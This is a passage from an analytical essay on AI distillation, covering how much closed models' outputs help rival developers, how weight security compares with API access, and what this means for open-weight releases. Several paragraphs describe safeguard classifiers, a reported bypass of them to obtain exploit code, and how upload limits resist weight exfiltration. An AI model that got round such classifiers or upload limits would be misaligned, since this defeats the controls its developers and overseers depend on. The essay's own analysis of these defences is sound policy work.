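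The difference between scores on public and private tests also has several possible explanations. Developers may train on material close to the public tests, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are. Distilled models may also be strong mainly on the kinds of question the distiller sent to the teacher. In either case, the lag on public tests understates how far behind these models are in ordinary use, and it is little evidence of where their ability came from.

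### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to express the benefit of distillation as saved computing power. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for that gap.

The first evidence comes from the Qwen models distilled from R1. Epoch AI compared the pretraining compute behind these models with the compute that would be needed to reach the same scores without distillation. Distillation reduced the compute several-fold for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and by a factor of a hundred or more for MATH, a set of competition math problems.

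The two results differ so much partly because of how scores respond to compute. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute raises a score by *b* points, then a gain of *g* points from distillation is worth a factor of

10^(*g*/*b*).

The 32B student gained roughly 10 points on MATH and 13 on GPQA. Suppose that *b*, the number of points added by tenfold compute, is 5 on MATH, where models are already close to the maximum, and 18 on GPQA (both numbers are invented). The estimated compute saving is then about 100-fold on MATH but only fivefold on GPQA, although the student gained more points on GPQA. When *b* is small, almost any gain produces a large estimated saving.

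The MATH figure also exaggerates the teacher's contribution. When DeepSeek trained the same 32B model by RL without R1's text, it made about three quarters of the distilled student's gain on MATH and just under half of its gain on GPQA. A developer without a teacher would have had to pay for that RL, but it would not have needed a hundred times the pretraining compute. (Epoch AI states in a footnote that the students had access to R1's token probabilities. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on sampled text, so the results are closer to an API customer's situation than the footnote implies, apart from the visible reasoning traces.)

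To avoid relying on two tests, Epoch AI looked for cases in which distillation had preserved ability across many more. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's effect. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

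By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's V3, compute is proportional to the number of active weights times the number of tokens, so both cases would suggest a several-fold reduction in compute. Neither case closely matches that of an API customer, because Olmo 3's developers chose their whole recipe and OpenAI owned its teacher models. The mini models are also noticeably worse at recalling facts.

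Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the compute gap severalfold but does not close a tenfold gap. A student much smaller than its teacher loses ability, and Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular tests, closed developers can keep their best models to themselves, and the student's developer still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

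### From compute to months

A saving in compute can be turned into time with an assumption about the speed of the frontier. Suppose that chips and better methods together multiply the leaders' effective compute by ten each year. A threefold saving is then worth

12 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 5.7 months,

and a fivefold saving is worth 8.4 months. On the same assumption, a company with a tenfold disadvantage should be 12 months behind. The lags measured with the ECI are four to seven months, which leaves five to eight months to explain, about what a several-fold saving would supply.

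The match is suggestive but weak, since the tenfold growth is only an assumption and other factors could explain the same gap. Ideas can also spread without access to a model's outputs. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that had only a general description of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. The tenfold figure also covers all spending on compute, including experiments and serving customers, and Chinese developers are not as far behind in the size of their training runs.

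The 5.7-month saving is also measured against having no teacher at all. A developer that lost access to Claude could still use Kimi K2.5, hire people to write examples or filter its own model's attempts. Losing access would delay it by the time that closed models' outputs save over the best of these substitutes, which could be much less than 5.7 months.

### Usefulness and replaceability

American officials make the strongest claims. The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development, and an official told Reuters that it was the main reason for the narrowing gap. CNAS doesn't estimate distillation's share of the progress, but argues that the effect is large. It says that better SFT helps RL, that the improved model's own outputs can strengthen the next round of pretraining, and that other Chinese developers can distil the improved model.

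CNAS's main argument is that capable companies in a fierce market put considerable effort into these campaigns, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they gained nothing from them. CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their reliance on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread.

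The companies' behaviour shows that they expect the outputs to be worth more than they cost. But at the prices considered earlier, even the largest estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax was only $10 million, so a fairly small benefit would justify the expense.

CNAS also overstates the volume. It writes that the tokens taken from Claude, even divided among three companies, exceed R1's whole fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude". CNAS puts that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens is 50 to 133 billion, which is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's alleged share was also much smaller than a third. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, its alleged 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

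Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026 that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers. Toner thought it was unlikely to be the primary factor in their progress, and that several others were at least as important. Some of these are legitimate, above all the skill of Chinese researchers, but others are illicit. A jury had recently convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. Two weeks before the hearing, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Developers could use stolen data of this kind for some of the same purposes as distilled text, and the theft would leave no trace in an API provider's records.

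Lambert thinks a closed model's outputs give a developer a useful start, but one that matters less as RL accounts for more of the final model. In February 2026, Lambert described distillation as a shortcut to more compute, since a company that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay an API provider to generate its training data. This would explain why distillation is attractive in China without making it essential. Claude was then an unusually good teacher for agent work, but Lambert expected other models to catch up within months, as they had in mathematics. In a later post, Lambert adds that after fine-tuning on such outputs, a developer still has a lot of work to do before its model comes near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

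Arguably, losing access to closed models' outputs would not even do rivals much harm. RL needs some early successes, and a developer can get them by sampling many attempts from its own model and fine-tuning on the good ones. This uses more compute than buying a teacher's text, but R1-Zero learned to reason without even this fine-tuning. The usual bottlenecks in RL are instead the supply of varied environments, reliable checkers, and tasks that the model can't pass by cheating. China also has plenty of experts who could write examples, as contractors do for American companies.

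That argument is convincing for mathematics but much less so for long agent tasks. Attempts at software tasks are slow and use a lot of compute, which these companies are short of, so a low success rate wastes far more of it.

The disagreement is clearest over the supply of expert data. CNAS takes the weakness of China's data industry as a sign that its developers depend on distillation. Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories before writing about the subject in the newsletter Interconnected, agrees that the industry barely exists. One Chinese team had tried local data suppliers and found the quality poor. But Xu thinks demand would solve this problem, because the business is easy to enter and needs no rare technology. If so, cutting off distillation would set Chinese developers back only temporarily.

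Xu expects it to hurt independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai most. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. As evidence, Xu noted that the three companies Anthropic had accused were all independent. Anthropic's letter alleging 28.8 million exchanges involving Alibaba undermines that evidence. Alibaba may still need Claude's outputs less than Moonshot does, but a company with its own data can evidently still want them.

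### Tighter access in 2026

If rivals slow down after providers make outputs harder to get, the change is a kind of natural experiment in how much distillation contributes to their progress. Several barriers rose at once during 2026.

According to CNAS, a provider has four kinds of evidence about a customer: identity, network address, behaviour over time and prompts. American companies check identity when an account opens and monitor the rest. Resellers defeat most of these checks, often by routing requests through Hong Kong or Singapore, but they can't hide the prompts. Reselling is well established. The largest reseller of Claude access had completed over 50,000 sales, and another company, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal expenses.

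Sharing evidence between providers helps, because a distiller can divide its requests among them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had begun sharing evidence by June 2026, but xAI was not a member. Lawyers were also unsure whether this was legal under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers. Cloud companies that resell closed models may see everything customers do with them, while the developers see little of it. Amazon, for example, promises customers that it won't show their prompts and outputs to the developers.

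The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) passed its House committee unanimously in April. It is not yet law, so it does not block any accounts, though the threat of sanctions may discourage some companies. Under existing export rules, the Commerce Department does not treat answers from an API as a controlled item, so blacklisting a reseller might not bar an American provider from serving it. CNAS recommends that the president close this gap with an emergency order.

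These measures did not stop collection at first. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September Anthropic linked over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. That is almost seven times the number Anthropic gave in February, although better detection may account for part of the increase.

Anonymous sources told Reuters that by late November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work, and that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's newest models instead. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

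The switch makes the experiment harder to interpret. It shows that Moonshot still considered closed models' outputs worth having. But a company that replaces Claude with Gemini can still distill from a closed model, so any delay it suffers is smaller than the delay from losing all of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released during the crackdown, also had the shortest lag at release of any model in Raschka's list, though Moonshot may have collected the data for it earlier.

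### GLM-5.5 and the chip rule

The most specific evidence concerns Z.ai, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites two people who said the model was behind schedule. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai hoped to finish the model by the end of the year.

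A second measure, an American rule in force since 19 November, requires licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that the threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200. Reuters' source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

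The rule is a poor explanation for the delay that had already happened. It took effect only a week before the report, and a model due in November should have been nearly finished by then. Data centres might have withdrawn capacity in advance, but Reuters' source presented the rule as a further threat. The delay could also have come from technical trouble with a very large model, or from moving training to new hardware, since Z.ai has begun to use a data centre with Chinese chips.

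For Moonshot, the chip rule may matter more than the safeguards. The company rents its training capacity abroad, and Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3. Moonshot expects that losing them entirely would lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more. No source has attributed a delay of that size to losing access to closed models' outputs.

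The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | If lost outputs cause the delay | If lost chips cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Begins after a provider blocks access | Begins around 19 November 2026 |
| Companies | Heavy users of closed models, whatever chips they have | Companies that rent abroad, so Moonshot more than Z.ai |
| Skills | Mostly those where closed models lead | Nearly all, especially those that need long RL |
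| Remedy | Another good teacher | Other chips |

Comparing lags before and after the blocks could give an estimate of the effect. Suppose the lag of companies that lost access rises from three months to six, while that of similar companies that never used closed outputs rises from four to five. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of two months. The comparison group is the weak point, because nobody outside these companies knows which of them distil.

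Z.ai itself could better estimate how much distillation contributed. It could start from one pretrained model, fine-tune one copy on closed models' text and another on the best substitutes, and then give both the same RL. CNAS assumes that a proper test would need whole training runs, but this one would not have to repeat pretraining, because developers use closed models' outputs mostly after that stage. Even Z.ai's internal schedule would help if it showed which stage was late and whether the team was waiting for data or for chips.

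### A range by type of capability

The ranges below estimate how many months further behind a rival would fall if it lost access to all closed models' outputs for a year but could still use open-weight models and the public web. They are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Capability | Added lag | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and following instructions | 0 to 1 month | Many open models can teach it |
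| Factual knowledge | 0 to 1 month | Comes mostly from pretraining |
| Competition mathematics and short science problems | 0 to 2 months | Open reasoning traces, and RL with checkable answers |
| Programming and long agent tasks | 2 to 5 months | Closed models lead, and failed attempts are costly |
| Specialist fields new to the developer | 3 to 8 months | Few good open teachers and little expert data |
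| Overall, on a broad index | 1 to 4 months | A mixture of the above |

The lag is now about four months, so the overall range implies that closed models' outputs shorten it by between a fifth and a half. Independent developers probably belong near the top of each range and large technology companies near the bottom. The ranges for agent work and specialist fields are the least certain, because the controlled experiments mostly used short problems and small student models. If GLM-5.5 arrived several months late despite adequate chips, and was strong in mathematics but weak at agent work, the estimate for agent work would have to rise.

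## Whether distillation undermines weight security

If closed models' outputs save rivals one to four months, a developer can lose part of its lead even if its weights are perfectly secure. The value of securing them then depends on what someone could gain by stealing the weights that they couldn't gain by paying to use the model.

### Theft, release and distillation compared

The table compares the three routes for a frontier model. The entries for theft are the least certain, because companies publish little about their security or about break-ins.

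| | Theft of weights | Open release | API distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | The complete model, without outer safeguards | The complete model, with code to run it | Some of its skills, in a different model |
| Delay | Hours to weeks after the break-in | Hours to days | Usually months, perhaps weeks for a narrow skill |
| Cost | The break-in, then hardware to run the model | Hardware to run the model | Up to several million dollars in fees, plus a base model and more training |
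| Skill and compute | Expert hackers or an insider, and chips to run the model | Ordinary engineering and the same chips | An AI laboratory with chips for training |
| Chance of detection | Fair for a large transfer, lower against a state or an insider | Nothing to detect | Good for a large campaign, but often late |
| Can the developer stop it? | Only before the copy is complete | Only before publication | It can slow collection at any time, but can't recall replies |
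| Who can use it | States, skilled criminals, insiders | Anyone, directly or through a hosting company | Developers with a strong base model |

Someone who steals or downloads a model gets all of its abilities, including those nobody has thought to test. Distillation recovers only some of a model's abilities, and the share varies. In the experiments above, one student closed 86% of the gap in competition mathematics after training on its teacher's full traces, while another closed only 19% in programming tasks with a teacher that returned text alone. Moonshot conceded that Kimi K3 was noticeably worse to use than Claude Fable 5 or GPT 5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

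Published weights are useful almost at once. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through the router OpenRouter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A thief could copy a one-terabyte (TB) file in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but might need much longer to plan the break-in and work out how to run an undocumented model.

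A distiller has to collect replies, train on them and usually run RL. Collection alone took 45 days in Alibaba's alleged campaign. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel AI, said that training a model as strong as K3 on Fable 5 that quickly would be almost impossible. A rival can also release a model quickly and still be behind. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six.

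Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). At that price, four billion tokens, the number DeepSeek used to distil R1, would cost $200,000. The 100 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected would cost $5 million. A distiller spends more on a strong pretrained model and the chips to train it further. CNAS therefore regards American chip export controls as a limit on distillation too.

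Thieves and downloaders need far less hardware, because they only have to run the model. K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, so holding them would take at least 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each. Three servers with eight of these chips each would cost about $35,000 a month to rent at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip. People who can't afford that can pay a hosting company per request.

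Detection helps less against distillation than against theft. If a provider stops a theft after a tenth of the weights file has been copied, the thief has little of use. A distiller interrupted at the same point keeps a tenth of the replies, which may be enough to train on. Distillers' systems also switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. CNAS says providers can't practically block the resellers' servers, because the same infrastructure carries legitimate companies' traffic.

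Distillation is the hardest route for a small group to use directly. A criminal gang with no base model of its own gains little from a collection of a closed model's replies. But if a developer distils such a model and publishes the student model, the gang can download it.

### Why limits on outgoing data don't stop answers

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, published when it released Claude Opus 4, describes more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to approve any access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, which makes theft slow because the file is so large. At one megabit per second, a thief would need 93 days to remove 1 TB and would risk detection throughout.

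These controls don't hinder a customer, because the provider sends the replies out deliberately. The replies also take up less space than the weights:

| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, at about four bytes of text each | 16 GB |
| 100 billion tokens | 400 GB |
| A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each | 1 TB |
| Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, as published | 1.56 TB |

The smallest set is about one-sixtieth the size of the trillion-weight model. The 100 billion tokens are much closer to the model's size, so size is only part of the explanation. The replies a distiller collects also go out over weeks to thousands of accounts, mixed with replies to other users, and each is an ordinary answer to a request.

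A provider could make the limit much stricter without affecting distillation. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that a company's best model may generate roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights, though the ratio is very uncertain. If so, the provider could cap the total data leaving its servers tightly enough to make stealing the weights very hard while still serving its customers.

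Compression would allow an even lower cap. The provider would keep copies of a weaker model inside and outside the protected servers. The outer copy would predict what the strong model will write, and the protected servers would send only the information needed to correct its predictions. Redwood Research thinks this might reduce the data sent to 0.1 bits per token in an optimistic case.

Suppose customers receive 100 billion tokens a day (an invented figure). As plain text, that is 400 GB, so a thief who could use all of that capacity would need two and a half days to remove 1 TB of weights. At 0.1 bits per token, the daily total falls to 1.25 GB and the theft would take more than two years. The distiller's four billion tokens would take up 50 MB at that rate, still only 4% of one day's replies. Any cap that lets the provider serve its customers will also let the distiller's tokens through.

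Redwood Research estimates about a 25% chance that such limits would cheaply prevent theft by anyone who can't physically break into the data centre. It also warns that an intruder who couldn't remove the weights might secretly run the model on the provider's servers and collect full reasoning traces, which customers don't see. 16 GB of these traces would be much easier to smuggle out than the weights. Securing the servers therefore prevents a particularly effective form of distillation, but it doesn't stop paying customers from distilling the model through the API.

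### What secret weights still protect

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for the public, and separate AI systems called classifiers check its traffic. Requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos is for vetted organisations and lacks some of these safeguards.

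Copying Fable's weights would therefore give a thief Mythos as well, whereas a customer who distilled Fable would rarely see its answers on the blocked subjects. The student model might still become better at hacking through general programming skill, as Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently did, but its developer would have to do more to develop that ability.

Anthropic can also improve the classifiers after release. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The bypass added little danger, since weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. But if someone found a more serious bypass in a stolen or published model, the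 developer could not make people with copies install a fix.

The same episode showed that a company can withdraw a closed model. On 12 June, after learning of the bypass, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July. Distillers kept any outputs they had collected in the first few days but could collect no more from Fable for 19 days, which no order could have achieved if the model's weights had already been public.

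Weight security matters most for models that a company never offers to customers, because outsiders cannot query them. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. A rival would then have to steal such a model or gain access to it through an insider or one of those customers.

Weight security also has gaps. Anthropic designed the controls described above mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes a version of the company's policy that covers organised criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders. A government that can recruit such an insider may have little need for distillation.

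### A simple model of delay

Suppose a rival would need *D* months to match a new ability without access to the closed model. If the model's outputs save a share *s* of that work, and collecting and training on them takes *c* months, then

lag = (1 − *s*)*D* + *c*.

The table uses *c* = 2 and assumes that a thief needs one month to get the model running. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Route | Ability that takes 6 months alone | Ability that takes 24 months alone |
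|---|---|---|
| No access | 6 | 24 |
| Distillation, *s* = 0.25 | 6.5 | 20 |
| Distillation, *s* = 0.5 | 5 | 14 |
| Distillation, *s* = 0.75 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Theft | 1 | 1 |
| Open release | 0 | 0 |

Distillation saves time only if *sD* is greater than *c*. With *s* = 0.25, a rival that could match the ability on its own in six months would lose half a month by distilling. But it could collect replies while its own pretraining was still running, which would reduce *c*. The earlier estimate that outputs shorten the overall lag by a fifth to a half already accounts for *c*, so it corresponds to *s* − *c*/*D*, not *s*.

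The difference between the distillation and theft rows is the time the owner gains by keeping the weights secure. With *s* = 0.5, this is four months for the easier ability and 13 for the harder one. Secure weights therefore matter most for abilities that rivals would need a long time to develop themselves.

The model treats theft as a single event, which may overstate its value to the thief over several years. A stolen model doesn't improve when its owner trains a successor, so the thief falls behind again unless they steal again or train the model further. A distiller can switch to each new model, as MiniMax allegedly did within a day. But the thief can also use the stolen model as a teacher, without limits and with access to its full reasoning and token probabilities, so theft provides everything distillation does and more.

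### Staged access and its price

A developer can limit distillation by controlling who may use a model, when, and through which product. This is called staged access, and its simplest form is a delay before public release.

Suppose the developer waits *m* months. A rival that works at a steady pace will have done *m* months of its own work by then, so the outputs can save a share only of the remaining *D* − *m* months. Its lag is

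*m* + (1 − *s*)(*D* − *m*) + *c* = (1 − *s*)*D* + *sm* + *c*.

Each month of waiting therefore adds only *s* months to the rival's lag. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and released Fable 5, the first public model of the same class, two months later. With *s* = 0.5, this wait would have put rivals about one month further behind.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that the wait also let the selected organisations find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them, and let Anthropic see how people used the model. However, most potential customers could not use the model in the meantime, and Anthropic gave up the revenue from them.

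A company that keeps a model entirely internal gives up direct sales of it. It can still use the model to write training data for its public products, as Lambert says leading laboratories do, but distillers can then copy some of the internal model's ability through those products.

Vetting users keeps some of the benefit from the public. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own experts, while most biologists outside the company got answers from Opus 4.8 instead. At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, but sometimes on harmless requests. The one Anthropic added in June interrupts routine programming more often. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

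Fable also has a classifier for distillation, which redirects suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user it has done so. This denies suspected distillers the strongest answers, but Opus 4.8's answers are still useful for training other models. The American agencies list Opus 4.8 among the models that Z.ai allegedly distilled.

Some companies might sell a model only through their own products, without an API. In Interconnects, Lambert expects this if distillation becomes an extreme risk, but doubts that any leading laboratory will give up its API soon. Businesses that build software on an API would probably move to a competitor if it were withdrawn.

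Removing the API wouldn't fully prevent distillation, either, because developers could still collect outputs through other products. Lambert points out that Anthropic's February post didn't specify whether the three Chinese developers had used its API, its chat app or Claude Code. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. Usage limits on subscriptions slow collection, and a product that shows only finished work would reveal less than one that shows every step.

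Restricting access also reduces outside scrutiny. Before release, Anthropic's testing and a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no general way around Fable's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found a narrow one within days. Vetted partners can do some of this testing, but the developer chooses them. Researchers with ordinary API access can test a model without notice and publish results that the developer dislikes.

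Xu, writing in Interconnected, expects restricted releases, like other limits on distillation, to set Chinese developers back only temporarily. Xu suggests that allowing some distillation might keep a competitor behind, on the theory that a student model can't surpass its teacher, but acknowledges that students sometimes do. Even a temporary setback may be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix software flaws, as Anthropic's partners did.

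### Leaky for what, to whom and how fast

Keeping a model's weights secret only partly protects the skills a company sells every day, such as conversation, mathematics and programming. Other developers with a strong base model and enough chips acquire these skills within a few months, though often incompletely for long agent tasks. Everyone else gets them when one of those developers publishes a distilled model.

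Distillation transfers abilities slowly and indirectly, if at all, when classifiers block them or they exist only in unreleased models. Someone who stole the weights would have those abilities in full within weeks. Securing the weights may therefore give a company only a few months' lead in ordinary programming, but it does much more to keep an ability such as advanced hacking from criminals, as long as the company doesn't also sell that ability to the public.

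## What distillation implies for open release

If others can copy a closed model's skills through its API anyway, publishing the weights gives away less than it seems to. But published weights are much easier to learn from than an API, so a release could spread those skills faster.

### Marginal risk

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made an early case for restricting releases. They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, but expected some future AI models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Such models might help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Attackers could remove a published model's safeguards and fine-tune it to add dangerous skills. Its flaws would be slow to fix, and defenders could not make others install the fixes. Developers could get many of the benefits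 of openness more safely, for example by releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access. Some withheld models might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that studies of the dangers of open models rarely showed what risk those models added. It proposed a six-step test of this added, or marginal, risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven studies the paper examined were incomplete by this standard.

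Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. They made the judgement about software flaws in early 2024, assuming that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, so it may not hold for today's models.

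Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which Kapoor and colleagues allow to be either the world as it is or a more restricted release, such as an API. Distillation complicates both. A company that sells a model's outputs should expect rivals to train on them and some to publish the result, so the risk from those later copies is part of the API's risk. Existing open-weight models may also have gained some of their ability from closed models' outputs. If providers guarded their APIs better, future open-weight models might be weaker, and publishing a strong model would add more risk.

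Comparing each release only with the one before can hide a large cumulative gain in capability. If ten developers in turn publish a model 5% more capable than the best one available, each can say it added little, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the starting model. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. That is the right way to tell whether a danger exists, but a developer deciding whether to publish also needs to know how much its own decision would change. Tse and colleagues combine the two approaches. They see little added risk in a model that duplicates cheaply available capabilities, want further evaluations when specified conditions are met, and reserve the strictest review for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

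### If rivals will publish the same skills anyway

The substitution argument against restricting releases runs as follows:

1. Rivals can reproduce a closed model's skills within months, partly by distilling it.
2. Some of those rivals publish their weights.
3. The public will therefore soon have the skills, whatever the original developer does.
4. So withholding the weights prevents little harm, and it denies people the benefits of an open model.

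Open release has substantial benefits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending sensitive data to anyone, and that researchers can keep using the same version after a company would have retired it. The evidence supports the argument well for ordinary skills, since the best open-weight models now trail the closed frontier by about four months.

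The best reply is that rivals do not reproduce all skills equally. A distilled copy is partial and late, only a developer with a strong base model and enough chips can make one, and providers can restrict the supply of outputs. If Kimi K3 is a distilled copy, it shows how partial one can be. The Decoder reports that K3 set a new high for open-weight models in offensive hacking but was still far behind the strongest closed models. Publishing the weights of one of those closed models that summer would have given the public a capability it could not get elsewhere.

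The point about supply is weaker. Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, and Xu argues in Interconnected that Chinese developers would recover even from a complete cut-off. But a delay is still useful if defenders can use the time.

The substitution argument also supports publishing later more than it supports publishing now. A developer that accepts it could withhold its weights until a rival releases an equally capable open model, then publish them with almost no added risk. At the current lag, users would wait about four months. The developer would have to compare the models skill by skill, though, because two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in what they enable an attacker to do.

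### Published weights as a teacher

The case for restricting releases has its own argument from distillation:

1. Someone who has a model's weights can see its full reasoning and all its token probabilities, and can query it without limits or monitoring.
2. Anyone can download published weights, including developers that a closed provider has banned.
3. Publication therefore removes the main obstacles to distilling the model, for everyone and permanently.
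4. So an open release spreads a model's skills much further than an API does.

Strong open teachers already exist, so publishing another adds little for skills that several of them can already teach. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Suppose a student scores 50 on a programming test and training closes 60% of the gap to its teacher. The student reaches 68 with an existing open teacher that scores 80, and 71 with a newly published one that scores 85.

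Even a much stronger teacher may not produce a better student. In Lambert's podcast *Open models recap*, he and Florian Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect, discuss how hard it is to catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. If training on another model's text were enough, anyone could catch up by training on theirs. Lambert says that many researchers have tried to replace QwQ-32B, an old model whose answers still make up the best open fine-tuning dataset, with a stronger teacher such as GLM-5.2, but they have not got better students, and nobody knows why. Training on token probabilities doesn't guarantee success either. In the experiment on merging specialists, a stronger teacher from outside gave worse results than the developer's own.

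The reply fails for a skill that no open model has. Suppose the best open teacher scores 20 on some dangerous task, the student starts at 10, and distillation closes 60% of the gap between them. The student then reaches only 16. If someone published a model that scores 85, the same distillation would bring the student to 55.

Most people who want such a skill would not need to distil the published model, because they could run it directly. Distillation matters here mainly because it can make the skill cheaper to use. Brand estimates that just loading a model of Kimi K3's size takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models run on a personal device. A small distilled copy would lose some of the skill, but people who can't afford a server and don't want a hosting company to see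 their requests could run it themselves.

### Whose release the danger counts against

In its February 2026 post on distillation, Anthropic wrote that the "risk multiplies" when developers publish distilled models, because capabilities spread beyond any government's control. The argument's premises are that a distilled model can carry dangerous abilities without the original safeguards and that nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic used the argument against Chinese developers, but neither premise depends on who publishes the model or how it acquired its abilities. A company that published its own frontier model would release all of the model's abilities, with safeguards that users could remove.

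The argument for restraint therefore applies most strongly to the first developer to openly release a model with a dangerous ability. That release spreads the ability from a few developers to anyone with the hardware, while a second model with the same ability reaches few new people. Since a developer can control only its own release, the argument gives it a good reason to hold back a model that is ahead of all open models, but only a weak one if open models are already ahead.

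Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put less weight on publication in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that the open weights of distilled Chinese models mattered far less than their backing by an authoritarian state. The two statements are compatible because they concern different dangers. A government that wants AI for its army or surveillance gains nothing from publication, and its most dangerous model may be one it never releases. Publication matters for misuse by criminals and terrorists, which Amodei calls a secondary concern.

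Governments have limited power over other countries' releases. Amodei opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once its weights are out. A government can restrict access to chips and closed models before an open-weight model exists.

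Restraint by one developer also achieves little if the others don't follow. Suppose eight developers could each publish a model with a certain dangerous ability, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so within two years. The chance that at least one does is

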